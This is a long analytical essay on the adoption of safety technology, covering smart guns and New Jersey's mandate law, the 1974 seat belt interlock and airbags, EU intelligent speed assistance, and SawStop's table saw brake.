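Weinberg and critics of the New Jersey law agree that it held smart guns back. The 2014 threats support this view, since the callers cited the law directly. It is harder to show that smart guns would have reached shops much sooner without the law.

Colt had abandoned its prototype and Smith & Wesson had already gone through its boycott before the law passed in December 2002. Legislators had been debating the bill before then, so the prospect of a mandate may have worried manufacturers somewhat earlier, but it can't have been the whole reason they stopped working on smart guns. Maryland's Handgun Roster Board, which reviews the technology every year, writes in *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) that the reasons Colt, Remington and FN stopped their smart gun work are "not objectively known".

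In November 2014, the attorney general ruled that the Armatix iP1 would not trigger the ban, so a shop could have sold it without causing other handguns to be banned in New Jersey. Yet as far as the Maryland board knows, Armatix never sold the iP1 in the United States, or the 9mm iP9 that it proposed in 2016. Dealers may have feared that a later attorney general would rule differently, or they may have remembered the death threats. But the pistol was also a weak product. NRA-ILA's *Attorney General Issues Report that Smart Gun Law is Not Triggered* (2014) called it "completely ineffective for self-defense use", and a small-caliber pistol that magnets could unlock would have been hard to sell in any state.

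Engineering problems also caused delays that a boycott of gun shops cannot explain. In 2014, researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology were working on a pistol that would recognize its owner's grip, and hoped to solve the remaining problems, including shock and heat from firing, within two years. Twelve years later, the Maryland board counted three smart guns on sale, none of which recognizes its owner's grip.

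Scott Bach, who heads the NRA's New Jersey affiliate, also said there was no demand for smart guns, according to WHYY's *A Jersey mystery*. He asked what would happen if an owner injured the hand that activates the gun, or if a spouse needed to use it. The spouse problem seems fixable, since a gun can have more than one authorized user. An injury is a more serious problem for a gun that depends on one hand's fingerprint or grip. While no smart gun was on sale, nobody could check how many buyers shared these worries.

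The timing since 2019 gives the law's critics some support. The Maryland board, which had little or nothing to report for several years, notes that activity picked up around the time New Jersey repealed its ban. But Maryland first approved a smart gun about five years after the repeal, so the match is loose. The board also sees no significant change in the number of companies working on smart guns or in their level of effort. Companies may have needed those five years to develop a gun once the threat of a ban was gone, or sensors may have improved.

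The law explains what happened in the spring of 2014 quite well, but it does much less to explain why large manufacturers had nothing ready to sell in the other sixteen years.

### Opposition to mandates and to smart guns

The NRA says it opposes laws requiring smart guns, not the technology itself. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, takes the same position. Its vice president, Lawrence Keane, told NPR that companies should be free to build smart guns and let the market decide, though he also worried that batteries and electronics could fail in an emergency.

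Critics reply that gun groups have also worked against the technology. Murphy accused gun lobbyists of suppressing it, TheBlaze reported when he signed the 2019 law. The NRA's failure to take up Weinberg's offer to remove the mandate also looks bad for a group that objects only to mandates. But the NRA had some reason for caution, since Weinberg could not repeal the law on her own and a promise not to "stand in the way" might have made it awkward for the group to criticize a bad smart gun.

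The 2019 law was a better test because it left buyers free to choose any handgun. The NRA's magazine still objected, this time because dealers would have to sell guns it considered unreliable (America's 1st Freedom's *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell "Smart Guns"* (2019)). This is also an objection to a mandate, though a much smaller mandate. It is less convincing because the law requires independent testing before the commission can approve a gun.

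Some supporters of smart guns dislike the new law too. Margot Hirsch, whose nonprofit Smart Tech Challenges Foundation promotes gun safety technology, told The Trace that even the milder version had created obstacles. Weinberg disagreed, saying that the law doesn't stop anyone from doing research and that manufacturers should worry about making a good product. She is right about research, but a start-up also needs shops to recommend its gun. New Jersey has more than 300 gun stores, so the first company on the roster could expect a few hundred orders, many from dealers who resent having to place them. Biofire turned down that chance, although it also said it was years away from being able to supply shops in bulk.

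Mandates do seem to provoke resistance, but the 2002 law made that resistance unusually effective because opponents could block the ban before it began. With a fixed start date, they would have had no reason to threaten a shop in Maryland. But nobody yet knew when a reliable smart gun would exist, and a fixed date could have left New Jersey's dealers with almost no handguns they could legally sell.

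## The smart guns on sale since 2024

Biofire, a start-up in Colorado, shipped its first smart guns to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). By July 2026 the Maryland Handgun Roster Board listed three models on sale in the United States, all 9mm pistols from small companies. None of the companies discloses its sales, but the Board thinks few people use these guns so far.

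| | Biofire Smart Gun | Lodestar LNK9 | Free State Firearms Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it recognizes its user | Fingerprint or face | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | A ring with a radio tag |
| Price | $1,499 and up | $994.99 | $1,895 to $3,495 |
| Where it is on sale | Maker's website | Maker's website | A few partner dealers |
| Best suited to | Home defense | Home defense | Police duty or carrying |
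| Maryland approval | December 2024 | June 2026 | Not submitted |

The minutes in Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting* show that the Board voted unanimously for the LNK9 on June 3. The Board adopted its July report at the same meeting, but the report still describes the Biofire gun as the only one approved in Maryland.

Biofire's pistol has a fingerprint sensor where the middle finger rests and a face sensor at the back, and either can unlock it. Other sensors then check that the user is still holding the gun. If the user lets go, it locks again in less than a fifth of a second, according to *Are You Going to Buy Biofire's Smart Gun?* (Sim, 2025), a hands-on report for the gun marketplace GunsAmerica. The owner can register up to five people.

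Lodestar had planned a pistol with grip sensors and a radio tag, but the LNK9, launched in March 2026, has neither (Workman (2026), in *Lodestar Technology Introduces the LNK9 User-Authorized 9mm Platform*). The Sentry has no fingerprint or face sensor, so it will presumably fire for anyone wearing the ring. New Jersey's attorney general rejected the Armatix iP1 in 2014 over a similar weakness.

### What the buyer pays

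If the Biofire gun costs two to three times as much as an ordinary pistol, the ratio Blocher and Buccafusco give, then an ordinary pistol costs $500 to $750 and the Biofire buyer pays $750 to $1,000 extra. Over 20 years of ownership, the extra is only about $40 to $50 a year, but the buyer has to pay it all upfront. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025), Biofire's founder and chief executive conceded to Massachusetts legislators that the price puts the gun out of reach for many Americans.

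The price may not fall soon. Kloepfer also said that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one, according to the Massachusetts Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology's *Final Report* (2025). If an ordinary pistol costs $250 to make, Biofire spends $1,000 on each gun, keeps $499 at its base price, and needs to sell about 100,000 guns to earn back the $50 million or more it has raised. If an ordinary pistol costs $350 to make, Biofire keeps only $99 per gun and needs to sell about 500,000. Both manufacturing costs are guesses, but the number of sales required may explain why no large gun maker has announced a competing model.

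### Will it fire?

In April 2023 Kloepfer demonstrated a prototype for Reuters (Dawn, *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* (2023)). He fired one round and put the gun down. Another man tried to fire it and couldn't. When Kloepfer picked it up again, it clicked twice without firing, then worked on later trigger pulls. A second prototype worked as planned. Kloepfer blamed mechanical parts made for the prototype, and said the company had fully tested the software and electronics. That may well be true, and production guns may not share the fault. At a demonstration for NPR the same month, at Biofire's own range, the gun fired for Kloepfer as intended (Michigan Public (2023)).

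Nobody outside Biofire seems to have published a failure rate since then. At launch, Biofire wasn't lending guns to independent reviewers. Its communications director told Lee Williams, who covered the launch for The Truth About Guns, that the company lacked the capacity. Sim shot one at a trade show in January 2025 and found it bulky but smooth and accurate at 30 yards. A single trade show session might reveal an obvious defect, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 500 uses.

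State approvals don't fill the gap. The gun passed the standard laboratory tests in Massachusetts, including drop tests, and a state advisory board voted for it in February 2025. Jim Wallace, a board member who heads a gun owners' group, voted no. In *Notes on the Firearm Control Advisory Board Meeting for February 14, 2025* (2025), he complains that nobody could tell him how the laboratory had tested a gun that needs to recognize its user first, or what happens when the battery runs out. Kloepfer's testimony two months later implies that a gun with no power should stay locked, because the trigger has no mechanical connection to the firing pin.

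Maryland's Handgun Roster Board approved the Biofire gun by 10 votes to 1, and the dissenter cited concealability and safety (*Handgun Roster Board Minutes*, 2024). The Board has since stressed that its approval is not an endorsement and that no smart gun has yet proved broadly reliable.

Biofire says it fired more than a million rounds in testing. That is a good test of wear, but recognition happens when someone picks the gun up, not each time it fires. A useful independent test would have many people pick it up in the dark, with wet hands or with a partly covered face. About 3,000 pickups without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the gun fails less than once in 1,000 pickups under those conditions. A state laboratory could probably afford such a test.

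The National Academies' *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) set the standard for reliability at as close to 100% as possible. For some households, a much less reliable gun would still reduce the total danger. Let p be the yearly chance that the owner needs to fire in self-defense, and q the yearly chance that an unauthorized person would do serious harm with an ordinary gun stored as the household would store it. If a failure in self-defense is as bad as the harm the lock prevents, and the lock always works, the smart gun is safer if its failure rate is below q / p.

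With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for p and 1 in 20,000 for q, that limit is 50%. A parent who trusts her gun safe might put q at 1 in a million, which lowers her limit to 1%. Someone who lives alone may put q lower still. Gun owners who demand near-perfect reliability may therefore be reasonable, but the parents from the first section who wrongly believe their teenagers can't reach a gun are using too low a value for q.

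### Batteries and narrow uses

The Massachusetts commission says the Biofire gun's battery lasts up to a month, with several alerts before it runs out. Sim puts it at a week. The difference could come from how often the owner handles the gun. Lodestar recommends charging the LNK9 every day. A "deep sleep" mode extends that to five days, so an owner who leaves the gun off its charger during a two-week trip would come home to a dead battery. A gun may sit in a drawer for years before anyone needs it, so the need to keep it charged adds significantly to lost use.

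The Maryland Board also considers each gun suited to only a few purposes. It finds the Biofire unsuitable for hunting, police work or self-defense away from home. The Sentry's ring could work for carrying, but the Board doesn't think the gun meets the needs of home defense. A sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, announced as a customer in April 2026, uses the Sentry when transporting prisoners. Kloepfer accepts the Biofire's limits. He says the company chose home defense because many first-time buyers want a gun for that purpose and are more likely to make mistakes than experienced owners.

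If a smart gun suits only some uses, buyers may add it to their ordinary guns instead of replacing them. If a father buys a Biofire for the bedroom and keeps an ordinary pistol for carrying, his teenager can still take the pistol. Most of the private benefit and much of the external benefit then disappear. The Massachusetts commission reports that about three-quarters of school shooters used a family member's gun, and a smart gun can prevent that only if the other guns in the house are also out of reach.

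### What people say they would buy

Two often-quoted surveys of demand for smart guns got very different results. One, commissioned by the gun industry's trade group in 2013, found that 14% of respondents were likely to buy one. The other, published by Johns Hopkins University researchers in 2016, found that 59% of respondents, and about four in ten gun owners, were willing to.

Both surveys sampled the general public, with about 1,200 people in the industry's and nearly 4,000 in Johns Hopkins's. The wording probably explains much of the gap between the results, each of which suited its sponsor's position. The industry's pollsters described guns with battery-powered recognition systems, which brings to mind a dead battery. The Johns Hopkins team asked about "childproof" guns and told people to imagine they were buying a new handgun. That left out the main reason people say no, which is that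 they don't want another handgun, or any handgun.

Gun owners were also less keen than everyone else in the Johns Hopkins survey. Overall, 59% of respondents said yes. If a third of respondents owned guns, and four in ten of those owners said yes, then roughly two-thirds of the others must have said yes too. Many of the others will never buy a gun, so the figure for owners is more relevant. Even the owners were answering about a hypothetical product, since no smart gun was on sale, and saying yes didn't require them to spend $1,499.

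Deposits are better evidence, and Kloepfer said in April 2025 that Biofire had received thousands of them, from all fifty states. But each was a refundable $149, and he didn't say how many people had paid the remaining $1,350. Americans buy millions of handguns a year, so 14% of a year's purchases would be several hundred thousand guns, and even 10,000 deposits would be less than 1%.

Low numbers don't prove weak demand, either. Biofire made only a limited beta run in 2024 and planned to reach full production in 2025, so some people who wanted the gun were still waiting. One of them commented on Sim's article that he looked forward to showing his at the shooting range. Most of the other commenters said they would never buy one, usually because they expected it to fail in an emergency. People who comment on gun websites aren't a random sample, but a first-time buyer may well ask someone like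 them for advice.

### Careless storage

A safety feature can make its users less careful, which economists call risk compensation. The Maryland Board worries that smart guns could have this effect. Biofire has marketed its pistol as one that people can keep in the open, even in a living room, and the Board is unsure how that would comply with Maryland's storage rules. Kloepfer wants states to rewrite such rules so that a smart gun counts as safe storage, and California has already certified his gun as a firearm safety device.

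Whether open storage adds danger depends on how the owner stored a gun before. For someone who kept a loaded pistol in a bedside drawer, a lock that works most of the time is a large improvement. For someone who used a safe, the smart gun has to be more reliable than the safe at keeping a child from firing it. That may be easier than it sounds, because 36% of teenagers told Hastings and colleagues that they could get at a locked-up gun. If the teenagers are right, a smart gun left on the coffee table would match the safe by stopping teenagers 64% of the time.

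This comparison leaves out thieves and the owners themselves. Thieves are more likely to find a gun that is in plain view, and people with enough time and skill can defeat a smart gun's lock, as they can most locks. Kloepfer argues that Biofire's design is harder to defeat because the lock is not a separate part. More than half of US gun deaths are suicides, and a smart gun fires for its owner even in a crisis. A safe adds some delay, which an owner gives up by leaving the gun within reach. Kloepfer makes claims only about child accidents and teenage suicides, and that limit seems right.

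No study has measured how owners actually store their smart guns. The Board knows of no public evaluation of the technology since 2013.

### Biofire's campaign against mandates

Biofire campaigns against laws that would force everyone to buy smart guns, even though such laws would seem to benefit it. It raised the subject with the Maryland Board without being asked, and has testified in several states. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that any mandate would amount to a gun ban, because Biofire makes a single model for a single purpose and could not supply a whole state. He added that a mandate would give one small company a monopoly. The LNK9's arrival has since weakened the monopoly argument, but not the one about supply.

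Biofire also has a commercial reason to take this position. Its customers are gun owners, and Smith & Wesson's experience in 2000 is a warning to any gun maker that seems to side with the government. Kloepfer says his customers' trust depends on Biofire defending their freedom to choose.

A vote in Massachusetts offers some evidence that opponents of mandates can accept smart guns. In July 2025 the commission recommended exempting them from sales tax for five years, and the trade group's representative and the two members appointed by Republican leaders voted in favor. All three voted against a version that required buyers to trade in an ordinary gun, although it would have dealt with the problem of the extra gun.

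Kloepfer blames New Jersey's 2002 law for scaring off investors as well as angering gun owners. The Maryland Board sees some support for this theory in the timing of the repeal, but Biofire's history doesn't fit it well. Kloepfer began working on the technology around 2012, founded the company in 2016 and left MIT to work on it full time in 2018, all while the law was in force. He says development took more than seven years. Counting from 2016, that puts the launch in 2023 or 2024, with or without a repeal.

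Developers other than Biofire and Armatix also tried to make smart guns. Kodiak Industries of Utah promoted a fingerprint-operated pistol in 2013. The New Jersey Institute of Technology had several state and federal grants for its own design, but its industry partner, MetalStorm, had stopped work on electronic weapons by the time of the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Thirteenth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2014).

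Other things changed in the same years. Smartphones made fingerprint and face sensors small and cheap, and venture capitalists invested in Biofire, the only gun company they have backed, according to Kloepfer. Selling through a website also helped, because opponents had no shop like Engage Armament to target, although a licensed dealer still has to hand over the gun. The repeal may have made it easier to raise money for production, which usually costs more than building prototypes. The dates of Biofire's funding rounds, and investors' reasons for joining or staying away, would be a better test of this than the launch date.

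The repeal also can't have reassured people who didn't know about it. In January 2025, five and a half years after New Jersey dropped the ban, a commenter on Sim's article still warned that the arrival of a smart gun would outlaw all other guns in the state.

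## Seat belt interlocks and airbags

American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. About a third of owners disabled the device, called an interlock, and Congress ended the requirement little more than a year after it began. General Motors (GM) offered airbags as an option from 1974 to 1976, and hardly anyone bought them. Yet all new American cars have had airbags since the late 1990s, and most drivers rarely think about them. Both features were at some point compulsory for every carmaker, so buyers could not avoid them by choosing a different brand of new car.

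### How the interlock worked

Before the 1972 model year, only about a fifth of people in American cars wore the lap belts available to them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, chiefly with airbags. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that Ford asked in 1970 to use interlocks instead. When the airbag rule fell behind schedule, NHTSA required interlocks as a stopgap from August 15, 1973 (Transportation Research Board, *Buckling Up*, 2004).

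Cars from 1972 and 1973 already had a warning light and buzzer, but drivers could silence the buzzer permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The interlock was harder to fool because it checked the order of events. The starter motor wouldn't turn unless someone sat down first and then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches.

The seat belt interlock stopped people from warming up the engine or moving the car a few feet without buckling up. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that she couldn't get her new car in or out of the garage without finding and fastening the belt. The law kept her dealer from disabling the interlock, so her teenage sons did it after two weeks. She didn't object to the warning light, which she called harmless and probably helpful.

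The interlock also failed fairly often. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) found that 19% of drivers reported a malfunction, and 9% had a car that would not start even with the belt fastened. About half of those with a malfunction were still driving with it.

### How owners got rid of it

Under the rule, buyers could not choose a rival new car without an interlock, but they could disable their own car's interlock very cheaply by pulling out a plug. Westefeld and Phillips sent observers to intersections in 19 metropolitan areas to record who was wearing a belt, then telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third said that someone had disabled their interlock, usually by disconnecting the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% left it connected but bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. Of those whose interlock still worked,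 about a third wanted to disable it, and many of them had never got around to doing so.

Overall, 59% of drivers had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36% a favorable one. Even among people who usually wore both lap and shoulder belts, 41% disliked it.

Some of the objection to interlocks was about the belts themselves. Only 31% of drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable. Among drivers who reported no discomfort, 72% usually wore both belts, compared with 7% of those who reported the most discomfort. Regular belt wearers lost little to a working interlock, but drivers who found belts painful had to bear that pain on every trip. L was therefore highest for the people whose behavior the interlock was supposed to change.

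The people who drove the most were the most likely to disable the interlock. Of those who drove 20,000 miles a year or more, 43% disabled it, compared with 28% of those who drove less than 10,000. High-mileage drivers encountered the interlock more often and had more to gain from disabling it, but they were also more exposed to crashes.

### What happened to belt use

The interlock got many people to buckle up. Of the drivers who said they rarely or never wore a belt in an older car, 52% said they wore one in their 1974 car. The roadside counts below, from Westefeld and Phillips (1976), *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, show how long the effect lasted. They are for drivers and front passengers wearing at least a lap belt.

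| | 1974 cars | 1973 cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 76% | 27% | 49 points |
| June 1974 | 75% | 28% | 47 points |
| October 1974 | 51% | 28% | 23 points |
| June 1975 | 43% | 20% | 23 points |

About half of the advantage disappeared between June and October 1974, and the rest lasted until at least June 1975. The share of people wearing both belts fell sooner, from 64% in February to 44% in July, as more people wore only the lap belt.

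The difference in belt use between the two model years probably overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece lap and shoulder belt and buzzers that were harder to bypass. The 1973 cars are still a useful comparison, because belt use in them barely changed while it fell sharply in the 1974 cars.

Little of the gain in belt use lasted. Robertson found in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* that about two-thirds of drivers in 1974 to 1976 cars wore no belt, compared with more than three-quarters in older cars. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a later NHTSA survey that found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models, which never had interlocks.

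### A persistent buzzer did better

Because the law changed partway through the model year, carmakers sold 1975 cars with several systems. For a short time they shipped cars with the interlock disconnected and a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver sat down and buckled up. Later cars had a reminder that stopped after four to eight seconds. In December 1975, Westefeld and Phillips asked drivers which system their car had come with and whether they wore a belt.

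| System when new | Said they usually wore a belt | Disabled it | Fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| Four-to-eight-second reminder | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| No working system | 24% | | |

The continuous buzzer, which let unbelted drivers start the car, seems to have done more for belt use than the interlock, which didn't. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, since drivers had to remember which system their car came with and the interlock cars were slightly older. Roadside observations of some of the same drivers put belt use at 65% with the continuous buzzer, 50% with the interlock and 44% with the short reminder. The order is the same as in the first comparison, but the interlock's lead over the short reminder is much smaller.

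The continuous buzzer did most for people with no strong feelings about belts. Among drivers whom the researchers classed as neutral, 69% wore a belt with the continuous buzzer, 54% with the interlock and 15% with the short reminder. Among opponents of belts, no system got more than 13% to wear one. (The classification is a bit circular, because it partly depended on whether drivers fooled the system.)

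### Congress steps in

Many owners wrote to Congress. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The final law, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, took effect in stages from that October. It barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or any belt buzzer that could sound more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It also let dealers disable an interlock when a car's first buyer asked. Only 3% of drivers of 1974 cars said a dealer had disabled their interlock, while 12% of men with 1975 models said a dealer had disabled the car's belt system.

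So Congress banned the continuous buzzer along with the interlock, a year before the survey showed how well the buzzer worked. NHTSA already had some evidence from a 1973 test with rental cars, in which drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on about 50% with only a light and buzzer. The difference was not statistically significant. The short reminder that replaced both systems had almost no effect in a later rental car test in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the reminder and 12.8% wore them without it.

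The backlash also nearly stopped NHTSA from requiring airbags. Time noted that few House members seemed to realize their amendment would do this. The final law let NHTSA require airbags but gave Congress 60 days to veto any such rule.

An interlock would probably annoy far fewer people today. Belts are more comfortable, and belt use had reached 75% by 2002, mostly because states passed and enforced laws requiring people to wear them. GM offered fleet buyers a milder interlock on 2015 models, which kept an unbelted driver from shifting out of park. Automotive Fleet reports that in a test with 32 Maryland drivers recently cited for not wearing a belt, belt use rose from 85% to 89%, and six drivers found ways around the device. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80% of participants found it acceptable, though only 32% favored an interlock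 on the ignition. Carmakers may now use interlocks voluntarily, but U.S. Code *Title 49, §30124* still bars NHTSA from requiring them.

### Why airbags sold badly at first

*Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) reports that GM had put airbags in about 11,000 cars by early 1977. That number includes Chevrolets in a fleet trial, so private buyers bought fewer than that many Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs with airbags. GM dropped the option in 1976. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) records later testimony from dealers that they often had to discount cars with automatic restraints by at least the price of the device.

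The consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton reviewed GM's documents and interviewed dealers and consumers to find out why the company's airbags had sold poorly. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) concluded that buyers' fears and doubts made it easy for them to dismiss airbags as not worth the money, and that sellers had to calm these first. GM's critics suspected that the company hadn't tried very hard to sell airbags.

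Price was a problem that no advertising could fix while sales stayed low. NHTSA estimated what a buyer would pay for airbags for the whole front seat at different levels of production:

| Cars per year | Price per car |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | $600 |
| 300,000 | $350 |
| 1 million | $320 |

These are 1984 estimates, not GM's actual prices, but they show why an optional airbag could easily stay expensive and rare. Few people would buy it at the low-volume price, and the price would not fall until many people did. Smart guns have the same problem today. Requiring airbags in all cars solves the problem at once, because every carmaker has to order in bulk.

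Even at $320, airbags cost buyers more than they saved on insurance. NHTSA estimated the lifetime cost at $364 per car, including extra fuel, and the insurance savings at $76 to $158. To find airbags worth the money, a buyer had to value avoiding death and injury beyond the savings on premiums. Most people do, but they may not think about it much in a showroom.

### From option to requirement

In January 1977, the transportation secretary, William Coleman, persuaded GM to build 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford to build 140,000, for about $100 extra per car. The plan would have given buyers real experience with airbags at a low price. The companies abandoned it in June, when Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, ordered automatic protection in all new cars by the 1984 model year. GM still planned airbags for its large 1982 cars, but dropped that plan too, as Nader complained in *Is GM Full of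 Hot Air?*

The Reagan administration first delayed Adams's rule and then revoked it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court found the revocation arbitrary and wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". A new rule in 1984 required automatic protection in 10% of each company's 1987 cars, rising to all of its 1990 cars. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws by April 1989, but too few did.

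The 1984 rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which moved into place when someone got in or closed the door. Automatic belts cost only about $40, and most companies started with them. But drivers found them awkward and unreliable, and many could unlatch them. Some designs also needed a separate lap belt that people forgot to fasten. Abeles and colleagues suggest that some buyers chose airbags mainly to avoid automatic belts.

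Airbags beat automatic seat belts even though the belts were cheaper and both met the same rule in the same years. This is better evidence than the comparison with the interlock for the appeal of a feature that requires nothing of drivers, though advertising and a bonus for airbags in the 1984 rule also helped airbags win. The three big American carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. The spread of airbags was already close to inevitable when Congress passed a 1991 law requiring them in all new cars from September 1997 and all new light trucks a year later.

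Carmakers' fears about sales turned out to be exaggerated. Abeles and colleagues found little or no effect on the number of cars sold. They also cite NHTSA's estimate that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003. The total must be much higher now, since only about 55% of cars and light trucks on the road had airbags on both sides then.

### Why the weaker device saved more people

A lap and shoulder belt protects its wearer better than an airbag alone. NHTSA estimated in 1984 that wearing a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths, while an airbag without a belt prevents 20% to 40%. But an airbag also protects people who would never put on a belt.

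Of 100 people in front seats, in crashes that would kill them all without protection, about 20 would be wearing a belt anyway at the belt use observed in June 1975. The 1974 interlock system would get another 23 to wear one. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, the interlock would save about 10 of those 23. Airbags would save 16 to 32 of the 80 who would otherwise have had no protection. This rough comparison probably overstates the interlock's benefit, because people in serious crashes wear belts less often than average.

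In the buyer's condition, the airbag's lost use, L, is close to zero. The airbag adds to P by raising the price of the car, but the buyer pays that once, often without seeing it as a separate item. The interlock was cheap but added to L every time someone started the car, and a driver could eliminate that lost use by pulling a plug. Removing an airbag would be more trouble and would save the driver no time or effort on the next trip.

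Airbags did require some changes in behavior. Early designs killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived, so parents had to learn to put children in the back seat. Still, a 1978 survey found that Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over devices or laws that forced people to wear belts.

### Judging demand before people have tried a feature

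NHTSA ran into a similar problem with rearview cameras, which it required in all new cars and light trucks from May 2018. The agency found that people who had never used a camera valued it less than people who had. Some of that gap could be self-selection, because drivers who already wanted a camera were more likely to have bought one. But many others got one in a package or a company car, and learned only then how useful it was.

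Weak sales of a new safety feature are therefore poor evidence that people would dislike living with it. GM's sales of 11,000 airbag cars were little help in predicting demand in 1990, when airbags were cheaper and more familiar. Surveys about smart guns have the same weakness, since almost none of the respondents had ever fired one.

Trying a product doesn't always make people want it, though. In the 1973 rental car test, a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system they had just used if it were in their own car. Almost exactly the same share of drivers later disabled their interlocks, although the match is partly luck, because drivers who had tried only a buzzer gave the same answer. NHTSA had surveyed these drivers but went ahead with the interlock anyway. A short trial may be the best way to tell whether people merely don't know about a feature or will try to get rid of it.

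### Speed assistance in Europe

As a compromise on speeding, the European Union has required every new car sold there since July 2024 to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to identify the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or a gradual reduction in power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the pedal, or turn it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

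That makes it more like the continuous buzzer of 1975 than the interlock. It never stops anyone from driving, and a driver who doesn't want it has to turn it off again on each trip. Turning it off takes a few seconds, which may be enough to make people who speed without noticing leave it on, but not people who speed on purpose. If the system often misreads signs, careful drivers will have a reason to turn it off too.

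## SawStop table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. SawStop, a company in Oregon, sells table saws with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. No law requires the brake and ordinary saws cost much less, but people have been buying SawStop's saws since 2004. The large toolmakers declined to adopt the brake, and the federal government dropped a plan to require it on every new table saw in 2025.

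### How the brake works

The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. The human body conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. A brake cartridge then stops the blade, in less than five milliseconds according to SawStop, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested one of the saws by pushing a rubber probe into the blade at one meter per second. The cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters deep, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), its proposed mandate. A cut of less than four millimeters usually heals without complications. A faster-moving hand is cut more deeply, and the Power Tool Institute (2006), the large toolmakers' trade association, warned that a hand can hit the blade at five meters per second when the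 saw throws the wood back at the user. Such fast contact seems to be rare. SawStop told CPSC that its brake had stopped the blade more than 7,000 times without a severe injury.

Each stop uses up the cartridge and usually ruins the blade, so the owner pays $95 for a new cartridge and $30 to $90 for a new blade. Aluminum and wet wood conduct electricity, so they can also set off the brake. The user can turn the brake off for such cuts, and it turns back on the next time the saw starts. SawStop estimated from cartridge sales that a saw's brake fires about once every nine years, including false stops. CPSC put the replacement cost at about $14 a year.

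Lost use is therefore close to zero for a cabinetmaker who cuts dry boards, but it could be much higher for a contractor who builds decks from damp, pressure-treated lumber. One false stop a month would cost the contractor $1,500 to $2,200 a year. The Power Tool Institute expected people like him to leave the brake off whenever they were in doubt. If they did, they would have paid for protection they often didn't use.

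Ordinary saws come with a blade guard, which has more in common with the seat belt interlock. It can block the user's view and has to come off for some cuts, so people remove it. In accidents that the toolmakers themselves analyzed, more than half of the people hurt on saws with the newest type of guard had taken it off. CPSC found no decline in injuries between 2010 and 2021, as saws with the new guard replaced older ones. (One CPSC study did find a much lower injury rate on the newer saws, but it covered a single year.)

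### Why the large makers said no

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the brake in 1999 and founded SawStop with three friends the next year. They planned to license the brake to other companies. The CPSC gave them a safety award in 2001, and its chairman, Ann Brown, said that "safety is good business." By January 2002, Ryobi had agreed to a preliminary license, and Black & Decker and Bosch were negotiating. All three had backed out by June (Judge Agee, *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, 2018). SawStop then decided to build its own saws.

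The Power Tool Institute blamed Gass's terms and the state of the technology. Gass wanted 8% of each saw's wholesale price, the rights to any of the makers' improvements, and no responsibility for their losses if the brake failed. In 2002 he had only a prototype, and it sometimes went off when cutting damp wood.

The royalty seems the weakest of these reasons. On a saw that sold for $179, 8% of the wholesale price was less than $14, while SawStop estimated that the brake system would add $58 to the cost. Ryobi's preliminary license started at only 3%, according to SawStop's complaint as summarized by Agee (2015) in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc*. The doubts about reliability are more convincing, since SawStop itself thought it might take until 2008 to get the brake onto every table saw.

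Arnold reports in *Table Saw Technology Aims to Save Fingers* that the makers also feared that selling some models with the brake would expose them to lawsuits over the models without it. Someone who lost a finger could argue that the company knew how to prevent the injury and had chosen not to. If one company adopted the brake, that would also help people suing its competitors. As long as no company adopted it, the makers could all tell juries that it wasn't practical.

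SawStop sued the makers in 2014, alleging that they had agreed at an industry meeting in October 2001 to boycott the brake. A former Ryobi engineer had testified about a group vote at that meeting. In Agee's milder 2018 account of the vote, the companies agreed to pool their test data and develop a rival sensor together. The courts dismissed the boycott claim because SawStop had waited too long to sue, so they never decided whether a boycott took place.

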